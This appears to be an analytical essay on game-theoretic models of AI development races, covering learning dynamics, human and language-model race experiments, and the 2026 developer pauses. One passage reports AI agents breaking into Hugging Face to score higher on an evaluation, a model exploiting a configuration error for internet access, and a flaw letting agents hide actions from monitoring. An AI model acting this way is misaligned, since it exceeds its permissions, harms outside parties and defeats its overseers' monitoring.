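A better learning rule would help in this game, but Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) prove in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no uncoupled rule is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if the way each player adjusts doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs. Most realistic learning is like this, since companies and governments see what their rivals do but not how they value the results.

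The theorem covers players who adjust smoothly in response to current behaviour. A later paper, *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006), shows that the theorem's result need not hold if players have some memory and experiment at random. If a game has a pure equilibrium, remembering two rounds is enough. A player repeats its action if no player changed action between the two rounds and its own action was a best reply. Otherwise it picks at random.

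This amounts to a blind search, which can take a very long time. In the pause game with eight developers, 57 of the 256 possible combinations are equilibria, and the developers have to hit the same one twice in a row. With one choice a year, that would take more than a thousand years on average. Hart and Yishay Mansour proved in 2010 that for any uncoupled procedure, the time needed to reach a Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players.

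James Sanders, Doyne Farmer and Tobias Galla (2018) studied typical games by generating payoffs at random, holding them fixed, and simulating players who gradually favoured the actions that had done well. In some games play settled, but in others it cycled or became chaotic, never repeating itself. When each player had many possible actions, the range of conditions under which play settled shrank towards nothing as the number of players grew. Players who forgot the past quickly were more likely to settle, though not necessarily at a Nash equilibrium.

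Games with random payoffs may be a poor guide to AI development, because real contests have structure that makes learning easier. In the c = 1 race, any sensible learner soon finds that accelerating raises its payoff. In games with strategic complementarities, learners also stay within known limits. The simulations are more worrying for contests in which each developer chooses among many research strategies and the best one depends in a complicated way on what everyone else chooses.

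A game may also have no equilibrium for players to settle into. In *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*, Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2018) describe a contest in which two players get a set of increasingly difficult code-breaking puzzles and whoever solves more wins. Each player can always solve more by computing for longer, so neither has a best reply, just as there is no best number to choose in a game won by naming the larger one. They compare this to Bitcoin mining, where miners use increasingly sophisticated machines. The result depends on computing time being free and having no fixed upper limit. If electricity and chips cost enough, a player will eventually do better by stopping, so the example applies best to a period in which budgets keep growing.

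A second example has a fixed limit on computing time. The players first play a guessing game that requires them to be unpredictable, and then whoever has more time left receives a bonus. Choosing at random uses up computing time, so each player would rather be predictable and save it, but a predictable player loses the guessing game.

### Keeping up with a changing game

Computer scientists have had more success aiming for low regret, a weaker goal than Nash equilibrium. A player's regret is the difference between what it earned and what the best single action would have earned over the same period. Several simple methods keep average regret low whatever the other players do, and they don't require knowing those players' payoffs.

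How low a player can keep average regret depends on how long the game stays the same. For a player with two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, a standard method that shifts weight towards the action that has done better guarantees an average regret of at most √(0.35 / T) over T rounds. If the player restarts this method after every change in the game, the guarantee is as follows.

| Rounds between changes | Highest average regret |
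|---|---|
| 4 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 |

A player needs four times as many rounds to halve its average regret. A shop that sets its prices daily gets a thousand rounds in under three years, but a government that reviews its AI policy once a year gets only ten in a decade. Even a method designed for learning can give that government only a weak guarantee.

Changes of player are harder to deal with, because a large group may never have a period without them. If each of a thousand firms has a 1% chance of being replaced in each round, about ten new firms arrive per round. Thodoris Lykouris, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos (2016) studied games in which players are replaced at random and the newcomers can have quite different preferences. They showed that in many auctions and traffic networks, average outcomes stay close to the efficiency already proved for a fixed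 population, provided turnover is slow enough and players learn in a way that adapts to change.

How slowly the game must change for play to settle depends on how often a change elsewhere affects what a given player should do. In a large market, replacing one firm barely affects most of the others, so play can settle even if many firms are replaced every round. A contest between a few leading AI companies can't tolerate that much turnover, because replacing one company can change what the others should do.

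These efficiency results also require a type of game in which low regret leads to good outcomes, and a race isn't one. In the two-country race with c = 10, two countries that always accelerate have no regret, because being cautious alone would have been even worse. Perfect learning would lead both to accelerate, and each would get −4 when both could have had 6.

Ioannis Anagnostides and colleagues (2023) studied games whose payoffs change from round to round. For two players with directly opposed interests who use a particular learning method, they bounded the players' distance from equilibrium by how much the payoffs and the equilibrium move. If the total movement grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the players are close to equilibrium in nearly every round. A single shock, however large, therefore has little effect in the long run. If change continues at a steady pace, the bound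 allows a permanent gap, and faster change allows a wider one. For games with more players and partly shared interests, their results concern correlated equilibrium, a weaker concept in which players may coordinate through a common signal.

The evidence supports equilibrium analysis best where players choose often, the game changes in occasional jumps, and no single player matters much. A race between a few governments or companies has few of these features, although companies that respond to each other every week are more likely than governments to keep up with changes in the game.

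### A race played by imitation

Evolutionary models include the learning process in the game. The best-known one for AI is in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). A population of 100 development teams meet in pairs and race towards supremacy in some field of AI. A team that follows safety procedures incurs a cost c each round and moves at speed 1. A team that ignores them avoids this cost and moves at a higher speed, s. The two share a benefit b each round in proportion to their speeds, and the first to complete W steps wins a prize B. An unsafe team has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Inspectors may also catch it, and it earns nothing in any round when they do.

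Each team follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the opponent's last move. Teams compare average payoffs with other teams and are more likely to copy a strategy the better it has done. Occasionally a team tries another strategy at random. Han and colleagues calculate how much time the population spends on each strategy in the long run.

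In the early regime, supremacy is close and the prize matters far more than the benefit from each round. With B = 10,000 and W = 100, the prize is worth 100 per round, so two safe teams get 50 each. If s is 1.5, an unsafe team racing a safe one gets 150 × (1 − p), and the safe team gets nothing. Two unsafe teams split the prize but finish sooner than two safe teams, so each gets 75 × (1 − p).

| Risk of a setback | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | What spreads |
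|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 60 | Unsafe |
| 60% | 50 | 60 | 30 | Unsafe |
| 70% | 50 | 45 | 22.5 | Unsafe |
| 80% | 50 | 30 | 15 | Safe |

Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones when p is above 1 − 1/s, or 33%. But safe behaviour spreads only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%, where it becomes risk-dominant. Han and colleagues call the range between these values the dilemma zone, and they think it is the only part of the early regime that needs regulation. With more than two teams in each race, the dilemma zone grows and there is no longer a zone in which safety spreads by itself, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team that wins.

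In the late regime, the prize is so distant that teams care mainly about the benefit from each round. With W = 1,000,000, the same prize is worth 0.01 per round, compared with a benefit of 4. Safe and conditionally safe teams dominate, sometimes even when all teams would earn more by being unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should encourage risk-taking in those cases.

That advice depends on two assumptions. The first is that social welfare includes only the teams' own payoffs, so harm to anyone outside the race doesn't count, even when a setback affects all the racers. The second, built into the payoff table, is that a conditionally safe team that has turned unsafe faces no risk of a setback. Without inspections, and with b = 4 and c = 1, conditional safety spreads against unsafe teams when p is above 25%, although being unsafe is better for all the teams until p reaches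 50%. If conditional teams faced the same risk as their opponents, both thresholds would be 50% and this part of the dilemma would disappear, though frequent inspections can still create one.

The model also doesn't describe a transition between the two regimes, because each calculation holds W fixed while the population learns. The calculations give long-run averages and, as with stochastic stability, don't show how long the population takes to reach them. If supremacy in some field began to look close after decades of looking distant, the model would predict that safe behaviour eventually gives way to unsafe behaviour, but not whether this would happen before the race ended.

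### Can imitation stand in for strategy?

Stafford and Trager object that this framework "does not model the actors' strategic choices". The teams in it don't anticipate anything, so they couldn't rush to build a lead before a moratorium or accept a pact because they expected to lose a race. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), by contrast, states decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard refrains from using a risky technology unless it catches up. This follows from what the laggard stands to gain, which a team that only copies successful strategies doesn't consider.

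Han and colleagues have a reasonable reply. Strategic models assume that players already know how to respond to each other, and the results on learning show that this is a strong assumption. Players who imitate others need only a record of who did well. Imitation can also produce the same outcome as strategic reasoning, as in the c = 1 race, where both end in mutual acceleration. And a conditionally safe team does respond to its rival, even if it doesn't look ahead.

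The reply works better for some races than for others. Teams compare average payoffs from whole races, so they can learn only after seeing many finished races. This is plausible in a narrow field such as speech recognition, where companies can watch what happened in similar fields, but a race to AGI would provide only one result.

### The race with people

Han later helped test the idea on real people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. They played in pairs, each as a technology company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5. Unsafe also had a higher payoff in the round itself, earning 2.4 against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe.

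Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and the players split the prize if they were level. Only winners and players who tied risked a setback, which would make them lose all their earnings from the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. Each race had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onward, so the expected length was nine rounds, although the instructions mistakenly gave it as ten.

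Fernández Domingos and Han look for equilibria among the three strategies from the earlier model and a fourth, which starts unsafe and then copies the opponent. Two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each before accounting for the risk of a setback.

| Maximum risk | Points if both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices in equilibrium | Unsafe choices observed |
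|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 | 100% | 64% |
| 60% | 27 | 100% | 56% |
| 90% | 7 | 0% | 56% |

The observed figures are averages from the second round onwards. At 60%, an unsafe pair gets less than half of what a safe pair would, but neither player gains by switching to another of the four strategies. At 90%, a player facing an unsafe opponent does better by starting safe and then copying the opponent. That player stays half a step behind and loses the race, but avoids the risk and expects about 17 points instead of 7. This strategy, conditional safety, is the only equilibrium among the four at 90%, and two players who follow it never choose Unsafe.

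People chose Unsafe slightly more than half of the time at both 60% and 90% risk, although the equilibrium moves from one extreme to the other between those levels. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the higher risk would make people safer, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Only the 10% group, which they added later, differed clearly from the others.

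The failure is less damaging to equilibrium analysis than it looks, because real participants had more than four strategies. In the 90% treatment, a player facing a conditionally safe opponent could stay safe for four rounds, choose Unsafe in the fifth and then return to Safe. This player has a 20% chance of winning outright, because the race may end before the opponent can respond, and expects about 61 points, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. The equilibrium at 90% is therefore not an equilibrium of the game people actually played, and nobody has worked out that game's equilibria.

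An evolutionary version of the model can reproduce the rough pattern across the three groups, but only with so much noise that the game's payoffs explain very little of what people do. In the best-fitting version, a player has about a 52% chance of copying a strategy that earns 10 points more, compared with 50% for one that earns the same.

In Fernández Domingos and Han's fullest regression, which they hadn't planned, the odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 80% higher after an opponent had done so. This fits the idea that unsafe behaviour spreads through retaliation or defence. But in the regression they had planned, the estimate is less than half as large and narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

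The title's claim about falling behind has weaker support. When both players had just chosen Safe, participants chose Unsafe more often the further behind they were, but this result is significant only when the analysis accounts for their first-round choices. When only the participant had just chosen Unsafe, the relationship reversed, and leaders took more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations may not be causal, since each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

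### The race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same race to large language models. The two-player version kept the same payoffs, risk levels and stopping rule, and the researchers also extended the game to groups of up to five. The models chose simultaneously, and a program kept the score.

In the first five rounds of two-player races, the models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22%, while three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. GPT-5.4-nano's 54% was close to the human average of 56%, but people responded mainly to what their opponent had just done, whereas GPT-5.4-nano's choices were hard to predict from anything in the game. Individual people also varied far more from one another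 than repeated runs of most models did.

At its main setting, the evolutionary benchmark was 99% unsafe choices at the lowest risk level, 98% at the middle level and 2% at the highest. Claude Opus 5 came closer than people did to this sharp switch, choosing Unsafe almost always at low risk and almost never at high risk. It chose Unsafe 33% of the time on average, which suggests that it was mostly safe at the middle level, unlike the benchmark. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because always being safe is an equilibrium at that level if players can choose only between always safe and always unsafe.

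For larger groups, Pham and colleagues tested only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, in 180 races.

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

These shares of unsafe choices don't support the idea that each extra competitor makes a race more dangerous, but they are at most weak evidence against it. There were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and adding players also changed the payoffs in each round and the length of the instructions.

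It isn't clear that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. They didn't run this full test on the models in the main comparison, which may do much better. But changing the description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most daring raised those models' share of unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points. An experimenter can thus produce almost any result without changing the game's payoffs. This makes language models a doubtful substitute for people in such experiments, though the sensitivity itself matters if companies start to delegate strategic decisions to them.

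### From nine rounds to several decades

The human experiment fairly tested whether people quickly find an equilibrium in an unfamiliar game. The participants didn't, even though they had written rules, exact payoffs and a full view of their opponent's record. Governments in a real race have none of these, so the result should lower confidence that they would play an equilibrium at their first attempt. But the participants played for only a few pounds, and governments have advisers and months to think.

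Each pair in the experiment ran only one race, so participants couldn't see how a race turned out and then try something else. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether people would eventually reach equilibrium. In many experiments on simpler games, people move closer to equilibrium with practice, and they might have done so here. The language models couldn't learn from earlier races either, because each race started fresh.

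Neither experiment included the changes that matter most over decades. The prize, the risk and the number of rivals stayed the same throughout, and a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk. Participants knew the chance that each round would be the last. The results therefore can't confirm or refute Greif and Laitin's account, in which cooperation slowly weakens the conditions it depends on. They also can't show what happens when a newcomer joins halfway through.

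A longer experiment could include some of these changes. Researchers could raise the prize a little after every round of mutual safety, tell only some pairs in advance, and see whether the informed pairs stop cooperating sooner. They could also replace one player in the middle of a race and count the rounds until behaviour settles again. To apply the result to AI, they would still have to decide how much time a round represents. Nine rounds might be nine weeks for companies that respond to each other's releases, or 36 years for governments that change course only after a presidential election.

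## How much the AI contest has changed since 2015

In the experiments, the players and the prize stayed the same for about nine rounds. The real contest has run for more than a decade, long enough to see which parts of a race model go out of date first.

### Who is in the race

A list of the leading AI developers in early 2015 would have included Google, which had bought the London laboratory DeepMind the year before, and probably Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu. OpenAI was founded that December. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021, and Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, started xAI in 2023. DeepSeek began work in China the same year. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, three companies that did not exist in early 2015, all backed a slowdown, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes.

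Some developers stopped being separate contenders in ways that are hard to classify in a model of entry and exit. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a well-funded startup, including two of its three founders. Inflection continued to exist but was no longer a contender.

The lead has changed hands too. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, OpenAI's GPT-4 was first for about ten months before an Anthropic model passed it in March 2024. A Google model reached first place that August. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused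 For Six Weeks*). A year earlier, Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average about three months behind the best closed ones.

A model with a named leader would have been wrong within a year or two, while one in which the players start roughly level would have stayed fairly accurate. The short lags between players also support the assumption in the two-country race that the loser still gets something, but they would offer little support if a three-month lead turned out to be decisive.

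### What winning is worth, and what it risks

OpenAI's founders and backers pledged $1 billion when they launched it as a non-profit. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the largest share offering in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The increase shows how much more investors now expect the winners to earn, although money raised isn't itself a payoff.

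Capability has changed even faster than that. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that in four years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Progress may also be speeding up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. It estimated that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that around 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Tech Trenches reports these figures in a sceptical blog post, *Same Song, New Ticker*, and adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a stochastic game, a speed-up like this changes the transition probabilities, which modellers usually hold fixed even when they let everything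 else vary.

Until recently, estimates of the danger came mostly from surveys and arguments. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Two safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, also found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

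These incidents are good evidence about how often containment fails, but much weaker evidence about C, the loss from a catastrophe in the model of two states considering a moratorium, because nothing close to a catastrophe happened.

### What the developers want and have promised

In 2015 OpenAI said it would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it created a company that could take investment, and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money. In October 2025 that company became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on returns, though OpenAI's non-profit kept control of it. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had also promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. No race model includes a player that quits to help a rival, and it is hard to imagine OpenAI doing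 so now.

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic committed to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Powell's distinction between preferences over outcomes and over actions helps separate a change in Anthropic's aims from a change in its expectations. A company would have rewritten the policy in just this way if it had always wanted everyone to be careful but had come to believe that its rivals wouldn't be, or if it had come to care more about winning. An outsider would need internal documents to tell which happened. The listing in November adds another possible source of change, because Anthropic now has public shareholders.

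### The rules

In 2015 no major government had a law written for advanced AI. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. According to the National Law Review, a July 2026 amendment delayed some of its duties for high-risk systems by sixteen months, to December 2027, and others by twelve months, to August 2028. California passed a law on frontier AI developers in 2025, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

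American federal policy on AI has gone back and forth. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report safety tests, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In September 2026 six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but the Associated Press and others described it as voluntary. Control in Washington will soon shift again after Republican losses in the midterm elections, and calls for new restrictions are growing, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

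The United States and China have only begun to write rules for each other. In September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026, from the Russian state outlet Sputnik). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two presidents agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions. The same day, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*,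 2026).

None of this yet amounts to the fine on acceleration that would change the two-country race. But a warning channel might matter more than it seems, because restraint in several of the models depends on how quickly each side learns what the other is doing.

The developers are also trying to write the rules. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, which would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Six weeks later Amodei argued that federal law should set a minimum that states are free to exceed. He also wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. A modeller who treats the law as fixed would miss the players' lobbying to change it.

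### What has stayed the same

The United States and China have been the two leading states in AI since at least 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in the field by 2030. In 2015 an analyst might well have named Britain as a leader, because of DeepMind. The US presidency has changed parties three times since the start of 2017, and the US-China rivalry has continued through each change.

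Dependence on advanced chips has lasted even longer. Researchers were already training neural networks on Nvidia's graphics chips before 2015, and the United States has restricted sales of the best ones to China since October 2022. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, it extended the limits to cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent estimates in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. He has an interest in saying so, but Chinese companies' efforts to replace American chips show that they still see the dependence as a problem.

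This favours models of two countries over models of named companies. Since 2017, the numbers in Abraham and colleagues' table would have needed updating, but no countries would have needed adding. A comparable model of OpenAI against Google would have needed new players almost every year.

### The pauses of 2026

A one-shot prisoner's dilemma predicts that nobody will hold back alone. In 2026 two leading developers held back for a while, which looks like a rare chance to test the model.

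AI leaders' statements about slowing down need to be distinguished from actual slowdowns. At Davos in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied "I think so", and Amodei said he would prefer that as well. Fudenberg and Koh open their paper with this exchange and take it to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. Taken literally, Hassabis's answer rules out a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player would carry on even if they knew everyone else would pause. But he may have been imagining an agreement that bound him too, which players in a prisoner's dilemma would also sign.

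The later appeals have the same ambiguity, since people caught in a prisoner's dilemma would make them too and still race. In June, Anthropic proposed that developers work out a coordinated way to pause (*Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a letter saying that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the American government to help develop the tools for a slowdown (text reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), but did not ask any company to slow down at that point (Fortune, 2026). On 12 September, within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

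The companies' actions are better evidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after the September incident and resumed on 1 October. Anthropic then delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic first wanted to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft.

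None of these pauses was part of an agreement. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood in August to a caution flag in motor racing, when nobody may overtake, but noted that the AI companies had no such formal arrangement. OpenAI had been training again for at least a month when Anthropic's delay began, so the two companies did not pause at the same time.

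### Did the cost of an accident rise?

In the two-country race, a player that holds back alone against an accelerating rival lowers its own payoff by 1.6, however large the shared harm. Greater fear among developers after the incidents would therefore not by itself explain the change. Concern for the rival would make little difference either. A player would choose caution only if it valued the rival's payoff as highly as its own, since its caution only helps the rival win.

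A cost that falls only on the developer responsible has a different effect. Suppose c = 1 and the rival is accelerating, so a developer gets 5 from accelerating and 3.4 from caution. Suppose also that accelerating risks an accident that would cost this developer alone 20, through lawsuits, lost customers or a stolen model. At a risk of 5%, accelerating is worth 4, so the developer continues. If an incident reveals that the risk is actually 10%, accelerating is worth only 3, so the developer pauses. Once it repairs the fault and the risk falls to 5%, it starts accelerating again.

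In September, OpenAI stopped after an incident, set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed. Pausing for repairs did not mean it had given up competing.

The same account fits Anthropic less well, because Amodei denies there was an incident. A company can learn from a rival's accident, but its own potential losses don't reliably make it cautious before an accident has happened. According to Homeland Security Newswire, pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max, although Boeing stood to lose enormously if the aircraft crashed.

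### Did somebody else change the payoffs?

Restraint may have begun to benefit AI developers. In August the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, and a developer that had already slowed down might expect an easier time from regulators. Responsible behaviour can also attract staff. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes this and agrees that the effect is usually good, but objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set the example, which makes others race too.

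Tech Trenches suspects a financial motive and points out that Anthropic keeps issuing warnings in the same weeks as its product launches and fundraising. The essay announcing the delay came out eleven days after the listing, and the shares rose about 7% that morning. But the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, so investors who had read it learned little new about the delay from the essay. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the rise can't show how the market valued the delay.

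The prospectus is better evidence because false statements in it carry legal risk. In it, Anthropic listed the delay among its business risks and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. A company that expected to profit from the delay could have given it more prominence before selling its shares, although American securities rules limit what a company may say at that stage.

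### Were the pauses too small to count?

As Amodei says, six weeks is a substantial part of a lead that rarely exceeds a few months. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and related teams, and more than 100 other employees are to follow. But smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November. Amodei also does not present the delay as the restraint that the race models are about, and he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) quotes this in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

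A prisoner's dilemma can even lead to a short delay if players choose how long to wait, rather than just whether to race. Suppose a developer's expected loss from theft of its next model is 1, and every two weeks of security work halves the remaining loss. Waiting two weeks while the rival carries on reduces the developer's expected payoff by 0.1 because it becomes less likely to win.

| Further two weeks of delay | Loss avoided | Cost of waiting alone |
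|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| Fourth | 0.0625 | 0.1 |

The developer, acting only in its own interest, waits six weeks and then starts training. If its rival is in the same position, the two still face a prisoner's dilemma, starting in week seven. Both would gain about 0.06 by waiting two more weeks together, since neither would fall behind. But each would lose about 0.04 by waiting alone, and a developer that went ahead while the other waited would gain 0.1.

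This seems the most plausible reading of Anthropic's delay, especially as keeping an AI model away from thieves also keeps it away from competitors. Game-theory models in which players choose how much safety to adopt, such as Armstrong and colleagues' race between teams, also allow each player to be somewhat cautious on its own. The 2026 pauses are evidence against models that give players a choice between only two speeds.

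### Or was the model wrong?

A prisoner's dilemma could still be the wrong game. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, once the danger is high enough, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival does. That fits the appeals of 2026 better than it fits the pauses, because such a firm won't stop first if it expects its rival to carry on. Kim describes the industry similarly in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*.

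Going first makes sense if the rival will see the move and follow, as when Country 1 moves publicly in the race with c = 2. Anthropic's aim of leading by example follows the same reasoning. OpenAI responded on the day of the essay with one of its own. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI should become and asked other developers to commit to never building superintelligence if it meant losing control. They set no numerical threshold or timetable and announced no matching delay.

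Each company may also be more than one player. More than a thousand employees signed the July letter, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, left Anthropic in September, accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. A delay could be a concession to staff the company needs to keep. In a payoff table that treats Anthropic as one player, that concession would look like a change in the company's preferences.

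### When a model can explain anything

Each of these accounts is reasonable, but the model has more adjustable numbers than there are events to explain, so an analyst can always find payoffs that make each player's choice a best reply. The two-country race has four such numbers (A, B, x and c), and a private accident cost adds a fifth, while three pauses are known, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. When OpenAI stops, the analyst says that the private cost has risen above 1.6, and when it resumes, that the cost has fallen again. If OpenAI had never stopped, the analyst would have said that the cost was below 1.6 all along. The example of the six-week delay has the same weakness, since slightly different numbers would have produced four weeks or eight.

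Revising payoffs is reasonable because payoffs change, and an analyst would be foolish to ignore the Hugging Face breach. But an event doesn't support an explanation constructed after it happened.

Suppose that in August 2026 two analysts had each written down the probability that, before the end of the year, a leading developer would delay a major training run by at least a month. The first believed in a simple race and said 5%. The second believed that private accident costs were rising and said 40%. Anthropic's delay should then multiply our odds on the second analyst's view, relative to the first's, by eight. If nobody had delayed, the odds would have shifted towards the first analyst's view by a factor of only about 1.6. A third analyst, who waited until December and then chose payoffs to match what had happened, would gain no support from either outcome.

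For a proper test, analysts would have to settle several things beforehand, starting with what counts as a pause. If the threshold is 30 days, Anthropic's delay counts and OpenAI's September pause doesn't, since it lasted less than a month. At 60 days, a six-week delay doesn't count either, so no pause in 2026 counts against the prisoner's dilemma. Anyone who picks the threshold now already knows which result it will produce. The definition should also cover whether smaller experiments may continue and whether withholding a finished model is a pause. Amodei says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead, which may have set it back more than the later delay did.

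The payoffs would need a source other than the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Analysts could use fines set in law, insurance premiums, lost contracts, or the number and severity of incidents that outside evaluators confirm. They could still update the payoffs if they fixed the rule for updating them in advance. For instance, the rule might let only incidents raise the private cost, each by a stated amount that depends on its severity.

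The rival explanations would also have to lead to different forecasts.

| Main cause of a delay | When it should begin | When it should end |
|---|---|---|
| Private accident costs | After an incident at that developer | When the developer has fixed the fault |
| Fear of a shared catastrophe | After new evidence of danger, at several developers at once | When the evidence weakens |
| Regulators, customers or investors | Before a vote, a contract or a share sale | Soon after it |
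| Leading by example | At any time, with as much publicity as possible | When rivals clearly won't follow |
| Ordinary self-interest in a race | When a flaw is cheap to fix | When another week costs more than it saves |

Finally, somebody outside the company must be able to check what happened. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Outsiders also can't check whether Anthropic follows its new experimental rule to wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Evaluators working inside the companies could record these dates. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to admit them, though thezvi reports that the evaluators haven't received the full employee-like access they were promised.

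Developers could make testing much easier by publishing the conditions under which they would pause. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that a developer pause certain work whenever one of its models fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers pause related work too. If a model failed and its developer carried on, everyone would know that the incentive to race had been stronger than its promise to pause. Anthropic's old pledge offered a rough version of that test until February.

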